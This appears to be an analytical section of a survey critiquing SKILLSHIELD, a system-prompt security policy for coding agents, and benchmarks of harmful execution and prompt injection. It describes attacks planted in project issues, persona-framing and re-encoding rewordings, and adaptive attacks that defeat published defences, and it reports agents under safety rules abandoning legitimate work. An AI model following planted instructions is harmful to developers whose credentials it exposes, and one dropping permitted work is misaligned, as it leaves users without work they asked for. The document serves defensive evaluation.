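Wu and colleagues chose RedCode because they considered it the only established public benchmark to measure both harmful execution and malware generation. But RedCode puts the harm in the user's request, so it tests capability A1, in which the adversary writes the task, and provides almost no evidence about A2, in which the adversary plants text in a project artifact. An agent that refused every openly harmful request could have an ASR of 0% even if it trusted every issue and would give a stranger the publishing credential. Nor does an ASR near 100% show that an agent would follow instructions in an issue, since it could ignore them all and still obey its user completely.

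AgentHarm and AgentDojo predate the current coding-agent benchmarks and use simulated tools. As Feng and colleagues describe them, AgentHarm tests direct misuse and includes harmless counterparts of its tasks, while AgentDojo tests indirect prompt injection, mostly in office work, and checks whether the attacker succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task.

SABER has 716 tasks in project workspaces, divided into three groups. In one group, the request is harmless but project files or tool output contain malicious instructions. The other two have no attacker, but the agent may choose a needlessly dangerous operation or miss a warning in the project that makes a reasonable request unsafe. Hu and colleagues report that even the best model committed harmful violations in more than 54% of runs. That figure includes accidents and can also count unsafe actions that a model recommends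 but never carries out, so it isn't an attack success rate for our adversary. Measuring the effect of planted text would require the results for the first group alone.

| Benchmark | Where the attack enters | Harmful execution (G1) | Harmful generation (G2) | Environment | Benign control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | The request | Yes | Yes | Container | None |
| AgentHarm | The request | Yes, with general tools | Not as a separate measure | Simulated tools | Harmless counterparts |
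| AgentDojo | Content that tools return | Yes, mostly in office tasks | No | Simulated tools | Checks on the user's task |
| SABER | Project files and tool output, in one of three groups | Yes | No | Container | No paired tasks, but labels over-refusal |
| V3AST-Bench | The request, project files, documentation, search results or command output | Yes | Yes | Container | A capability twin for each task |

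V3AST-Bench covers the widest range of attacks, including unsafe dependencies and code with planted weaknesses. Feng and colleagues found that models were generally less aware of risk when attacks came from the environment than from the user. A benchmark limited to attacks from the user could therefore overstate how safe an agent is against outsiders who attack through the environment.

Part of RedCode could be adapted to test planted text. The tester could keep the container, the asset and the script that inspects it, but replace the user's request with an honest one and move the harmful instruction into an issue. The scoring would have to change, because refusal is the right response to a harmful request from the user, but an agent asked for a repair should complete it and ignore a stranger's request for the credential. An agent that refuses the whole job protects the credential but lets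 the stranger stop the work, so the tester has to record harm and task completion separately.

They also have to record whether the agent opened the issue. V3AST-Bench avoids this by placing the risky material where the agent must encounter it to finish the task, so no run is wasted on an agent that never saw the attack. But in the notation used earlier for a planted attack, it measures $P(E \mid R)$, the chance of harm once the agent has read the text. To estimate the risk for the broken build, the tester would still need $P(R)$, the chance that an agent repairing it opens that issue.

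## What does a defence's score against this adversary show?

A tester can measure a defence's effect by running the same benchmark on an agent with and without it. Wu and colleagues did this for SKILLSHIELD, the security policy they add to an agent's system prompt. With one policy for every kind of attack, harmful execution requests succeeded in 43.6% of cases, down from 67.4%. A developer can't tell from these two rates why fewer attacks succeeded or whether the agent can still repair a build.

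### How SKILLSHIELD writes its rules

A language model writes the policy before deployment, from known attacks or from recorded failures. For an attack-derived policy, the model reads each attack and proposes a technical check that would have stopped it, such as watching for code that reads a sensitive file and then contacts the network. For a failure-derived policy, the researchers run the undefended agent on the attacks and keep the cases in which it didn't refuse. The model then identifies why the agent didn't refuse and which signs should have revealed the attack's purpose.

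Attack-derived rules are easy for a person to check and extend, but they can miss a command that nobody listed. Failure-derived rules describe intentions, so they may still apply when the wording changes. They are also vaguer, and legitimate requests can match them.

The model merges the rules into a document of at most 10,000 characters, or about 2,400 tokens. It processes the rules in batches of 2,000 characters, rewrites the document after each batch, and stops once the document is 90% full. Attacks late in the collection may therefore add nothing to the document.

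A short fixed preamble before the document instructs the agent to refuse a harmful request completely, without running a safer version of it. In a test on DeepSeek V3.2, removing the preamble changed the attack success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the rules produced nearly all of the effect.

If $w$ is the preamble and $s$ the document, the agent's next action is

$$a_i = M(w \oplus s \oplus P \oplus h_{<i}).$$

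The policy is part of the input at every step, but it works only if the model follows it. Wu and colleagues state their aim as

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s} R_{\text{mal}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_{\text{ref}}(s) < \varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\text{mal}}$ is the expected harm on malicious tasks, $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent declines on safety grounds, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of such refusals the operator will tolerate. The constraint covers refusals only. A policy that stopped the agent from finishing any honest work, without ever making it refuse, would satisfy the constraint perfectly.

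### Six models and nine set-ups

The researchers tested six models, each from a different developer, with sizes from about 8 billion to more than 100 billion parameters. They ran all six in mini-SWE-agent, a simple research harness, and repeated part of the work in OpenCode and Pi. Half of RedCode supplied the attacks used to write policies, and the other half supplied the test cases.

This split excludes the test cases from the examples used to write the policy, but it leaves in close variants of them. For each scenario, the policy is written from about 15 of the 30 versions and tested on the rest. In a harder test, the policy was written without examples from one whole class of attack. On DeepSeek V3.2, attacks from the omitted class succeeded 43.9% of the time, compared with 34.1% for classes the policy covered and 79.0% with no defence. The rules therefore carry over to new kinds of attack,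 although the success rate for these attacks is about ten percentage points higher than for the covered classes.

Wu and colleagues compared SKILLSHIELD with five other defences: Spotlighting, TaskShield, Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard 2 and AGrail. Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier that checks a request before the agent starts, and AGrail generates safety checks for each command before it runs.

SKILLSHIELD policies came in three scopes, all with the same length limit. A general policy covers all 27 classes of execution attack, a group policy covers six to eight classes with similar mechanisms, and a class policy covers only one. The results in the table are averages over the six models, and those for SKILLSHIELD use attack-derived policies. The "failed" column is what remains after subtracting refusals and successes.

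| Defence | Refused | Failed | Succeeded | Malware severity (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 3.37 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.1% | 21.3% | 67.6% | 3.45 |
| Spotlighting | 13.8% | 22.0% | 64.2% | 2.00 |
| TaskShield | 28.3% | 20.6% | 51.1% | 1.71 |
| AGrail | 34.0% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 1.49 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.2% | 11.1% | 42.7% | 1.40 |
| SKILLSHIELD, general | 28.1% | 28.3% | 43.6% | 0.58 |
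| SKILLSHIELD, by group | 36.9% | 26.9% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| SKILLSHIELD, by class | 48.6% | 36.9% | 14.5% | 0.42 |

Failure-derived policies did slightly better on average than attack-derived ones. Execution attacks succeeded in 40.1% of cases with a general policy, 35.4% with group policies and 10.1% with class policies. The advantage of failure-derived policies held for every model only at the class level. At the general and group levels, attack-derived policies did better when GPT-oss-120B was excluded.

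SKILLSHIELD's clearest success is against malware requests, where even its general policy left severity at less than half the level left by Llama Guard 3. On execution, the general policy and Llama Guard 3 score about the same. SKILLSHIELD needs no second model, whereas Llama Guard 3 runs an 8-billion-parameter classifier on every request.

Small differences in these figures mean little. Wu and colleagues ran the undefended agents more than once, and the average execution success rate was 67.4% in one set of results and 66.2% in another. These agents refused 32.5% of malware requests in one set and 14.6% in the other, although the average severity hardly changed. The paper doesn't explain why the refusal rates differ.

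### What the operator has to know in advance

Every attack in the class-policy runs was tested against the policy written for its own class, so the low success rates depend on knowledge that most operators don't have. Wu and colleagues present these results as an upper bound on what a narrow policy can achieve, and they could apply to a service so limited that only one kind of attack is possible. The developer with the broken build can't know whether a stranger wants to steal a credential, delete files or install something. Picking the right policy for each request would require a detector, which their design rules out. The relevant figure for that developer is therefore the 43.6% success rate under the general policy.

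A group policy requires less foresight, but more attacks succeed if the operator guesses the wrong group. On DeepSeek V3.2, attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time within the group the policy covered and 44.8% outside it. Under the general policy, 34.1% succeeded, so the operator gained nothing by specialising on this model.

Results also vary by the type of attack. The general policy reduced success from 62.9% to 16.8% for attacks that send data out or take remote control, which is encouraging for preventing credential theft. For the group that RedCode bases on insecure program logic, such as weak cryptography, it reduced success only from 72.9% to 66.8%. Class policies lowered the rate for that group to 19.2%, which accounts for more than two fifths of the overall improvement from 43.6% to 14.5%. Many cases in the group only ask the agent to run insecure code, so much of the class policies'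 advantage comes from cases where stopping the agent isn't clearly right.

Limited space was only part of the problem with broad policies. Attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases against class policies that were pasted together and cut to 10,000 characters, compared with 36.2% against group policies that the model had merged by rewriting. The rewriting apparently removed useful detail, but with only six models, the difference isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.094$).

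Wu and colleagues say that pasting recovers 59% of the 29-point gap between the general policy and the class policies. This overstates the effect of pasting, because each pasted policy covered only one group and also benefited from that narrower scope. Pasting itself accounts for 9.7 points, about a third of the gap.

### Attacks that fail without a refusal

The attack success rate alone doesn't show how many attacks a defence refuses and how many of the rest succeed. Llama Guard 3 and the general policy have almost the same rate. Llama Guard 3 rejects nearly half of the requests and does nothing about the others, of which 79% succeed. Agents with the general policy refuse far fewer, but only 61% of the attacks they don't refuse succeed.

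The difference is extreme for GPT-oss-120B. Under the failure-derived general policy, its attack success rate was 7.4%, by far the lowest of the six. It refused 0.1% of the requests, and the other 92.5% ended in failure. With no policy, it had refused 9.2% and failed on about 23%, so adding a policy full of instructions to refuse almost eliminated recorded refusals and roughly quadrupled failures.

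Two explanations are plausible. The model may have refused in a form that the scoring script didn't recognise, in which case it behaved well and the label is wrong. Or the policy may have disrupted the model's use of the harness so badly that it couldn't run commands properly, in which case it would probably fail at legitimate tasks too.

Results from the other harnesses favour the first explanation. With failure-derived class policies, GPT-oss-120B refused 93.3% of execution requests in OpenCode and 95.6% in Pi, but 0.1% in mini-SWE-agent, where it was probably also trying to refuse. But the researchers wrote new policies for each harness, so someone would have to read the trajectories to settle the question.

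One model can also shift an average of six. Without GPT-oss-120B, the failure-derived general policy's average success rate is 46.7% instead of 40.1%.

A low attack success rate can be misleading. Two of the smaller models, Ministral-3-8B and Nemotron-Nano-9B, had rates near zero in OpenCode and Pi before anyone added a defence, because they couldn't reliably use the tools. Wu and colleagues rightly left them out of that comparison. Among the four models that could use the tools, class policies reduced average attack success from 71.3% to 27.4% in OpenCode and from 65.2% to 27.4% in Pi. However, the rate for one of the four, Seed 1.6 Flash, fell only from 67.2% to 57.0% in OpenCode.

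A recorded refusal doesn't always mean the attack stopped. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for weaknesses in mobile apps, counted 66 Claude Code runs with at least one refusal, caused by a block on the provider's side. In 11 of them, the agent still triggered the weakness it was looking for. RedCode's scripts put each case in exactly one category, so they can't record both a refusal and a successful attack in the same run. A tester would learn more by recording separately whether the agent ever refused and whether the harm occurred.

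### The stated adversary and the tested one

The threat model describes a more capable adversary than the experiments used.

| Capability | What the threat model allows | What the experiments covered |
|---|---|---|
| A1: write the request | Any task | RedCode's harmful requests |
| A2: plant instructions | Issues, pull requests, packages and documentation | Not tested separately |
| A3: reformulate a request | Any rewording or re-encoding | Two fixed methods |
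| A4: no deployment access | Code, weights and prompt stay out of reach | The same |
| A5: know about the policy | How the researchers write policies, and published examples | Not tested |

Because A2 wasn't tested, the results don't cover a stranger who files an issue. A policy in the system prompt does stay active when the agent reads project files, as Wu and colleagues argue, but that doesn't tell us what the agent will do. The preamble requires the agent to refuse harmful user requests in full. When the harmful instruction is in an issue, the agent should ignore it and finish the repair. The agent might apply the rule too broadly and abandon the repair, or read it too literally and decide that it doesn't cover issues because they aren't user requests.

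For A3, the researchers used two methods. One surrounds the request with a persona and a hypothetical scenario, and the other re-encodes some of the request's words. The policies had not included examples of either method. The table gives execution success rates, again with attack-derived policies.

| Defence | Original wording | Persona framing | Re-encoded words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 68.3% | 47.4% |
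| Prompt Guard 2 | 67.6% | 0.2% | 49.3% |
| TaskShield | 51.1% | 44.4% | 38.5% |
| AGrail | 43.3% | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 43.2% | 30.6% |
| SKILLSHIELD, general | 43.6% | 51.5% | 34.6% |
| SKILLSHIELD, by group | 36.2% | 47.1% | 32.0% |
| SKILLSHIELD, by class | 14.5% | 35.0% | 18.2% |

Persona framing barely affected undefended agents, but it weakened every version of SKILLSHIELD. The general policy no longer matched Llama Guard 3, and the attack success rate against the class policies more than doubled. Failure-derived policies weakened too, although they should cope better with new wording. Under persona framing, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time against the general failure-derived policy, 52.1% against the group policies and 31.2% against the class policies, so the group policies ended up weaker than the general one.

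Re-encoding made attacks fail against undefended agents too, probably because the models had trouble reading the request. The lower rates in the last column therefore don't mean that the defences worked better.

Prompt Guard 2 has both the highest and the lowest attack success rate of all the defences in the table. It let through almost all the requests in their original wording, but blocked 99.6% of those with persona framing because it detected the template. If a tester had used only persona framing, Prompt Guard 2 would have looked nearly perfect, even though an attacker could have bypassed it with the original wording.

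SKILLSHIELD still protected against malware requests that used persona framing or re-encoding. With the general policy, average severity was 0.44 under persona framing and 0.42 with re-encoding. However, severity without the defence also fell by about half under these methods, so there was less harm to prevent.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Neither method of reformulation responded to SKILLSHIELD. An adaptive attacker would try a request, see what happened and revise it. If $V$ is the set of wordings available to the attacker and $v_0$ is the one the tester happened to use, then

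$$\max_{v \in V} \text{ASR}(v) \;\geq\; \text{ASR}(v_0),$$

because the attacker can always fall back on $v_0$. A score against fixed attacks is therefore a minimum for what an adaptive attacker could achieve. For the general policy, choosing the best of just the three wordings in the table already raises 43.6% to 51.5%. An attacker who chose separately for each request could only do better.

Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than its published score suggests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% for adapted attacks against most of the 12 published defences it tested, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

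Weaker attackers can also get past defences. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection with an attacker that doesn't know which defence is in place, sees only whether each attempt worked, and can make only a small number of attempts. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the classifier PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that agent, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against the adapted attacks.

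That exception supports the view that limits on actions stay effective longer than attempts to recognise bad text. But such limits depend on knowing what the user wants. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content said, as a developer does when telling an agent to "sort out this issue".

The average effect may be smaller than in these examples. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. Averaged over the defences, the success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks on a small Qwen model. On a small Llama model, it was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

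None of these studies tested SKILLSHIELD, so its rate against an adaptive attacker is unknown. Wu and colleagues accept that knowing a policy exactly could help an attacker find what it omits. The stranger in the broken-build specification knows the policy exactly and can practise attacks on their own copy of the agent. A 10,000-character policy must leave out a lot, and a policy derived from attacks is practically a list of what it covers.

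### Refusing honest work and failing to finish it

To check that SKILLSHIELD doesn't make models refuse honest developers' requests, Wu and colleagues gave each model 731 ordinary task descriptions from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering work. The average refusal rate was about 0.14%, or roughly six of 4,386 calls. Failure-derived group policies had the highest average rate, 1.49%, while the five other defences caused no safety refusals.

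These are very good results for what they measure. Each model received a task description and replied once. It had no repository to work in, and nobody checked whether it could complete the task. The 0.14% would be the same if an agent accepted a repair but refused halfway through, when it opened a test that reads a password file or contacts a server, or if it finished and produced a patch that doesn't work.

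This gap is most serious for GPT-oss-120B. If the policy made the model fail at harmful tasks by disrupting its tool use, the model might also fail at honest tasks while its benign refusal rate stayed close to zero.

A defence that changes the model itself can prevent many attacks by making the agent less able to issue valid commands, which also makes it less useful. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions trained to resist attacks. The ordinary models produced a valid first action in 96.9–97.9% of cases, and the defended ones in 22.7–53.6%. One defended model completed only 1.0% of its tasks.

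SKILLSHIELD only adds text to the prompt, which may do less harm to task success. Two studies of instruction files offer weak evidence that long prompt instructions don't reduce it. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) placed a project's full AGENTS.md in every system prompt and found no effect on whether agents completed real tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) also found no significant change in success, though the files consistently made agents take more steps and cost more. These results may not apply to a security policy, because it gives agents reasons to stop rather than advice about how to do the work.

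Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, come closer to the missing test. Like Wu and colleagues, they derive written rules from an agent's recorded failures, but they measure whether the work gets done. Each of their 100 multi-step tasks had one step that was a trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without.

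| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something abnormal | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Agent refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Agent finished all the legitimate work that was possible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Everything went right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules raised the share of runs in which everything went right by 13 points. But they also led the agent to drop legitimate work in nearly a fifth of runs, often because it stopped after spotting the trap when it could have continued with the rest of the task. A test that used only clean tasks, like the 731 descriptions, could not have detected this problem. A developer whose repository contains a malicious issue would give the agent the same mix of legitimate work and a trap.

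The fall from 49.0% to 42.0% isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.199$), so Dai and Wang say it is no evidence of a systematic loss. But the 95% interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so a serious loss is quite possible. The three reviewers could also see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgements. All the runs used one small model and one repository, so the 19.3% shouldn't be transferred to SKILLSHIELD.

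Defences that block actions can also reduce completed work without causing refusals. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 terminal tasks, with and without strict limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights. Under the limits, every combination's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. The limits made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, while the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. The agents kept trying until they ran out of time, or finished with a wrong solution.

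A fair comparison between SKILLSHIELD and a sandbox would therefore run complete tasks under both. For the broken build, some runs would use a clean repository and others a repository containing a malicious issue, and the tester would record whether the credential left the laptop and whether the build worked at the end.
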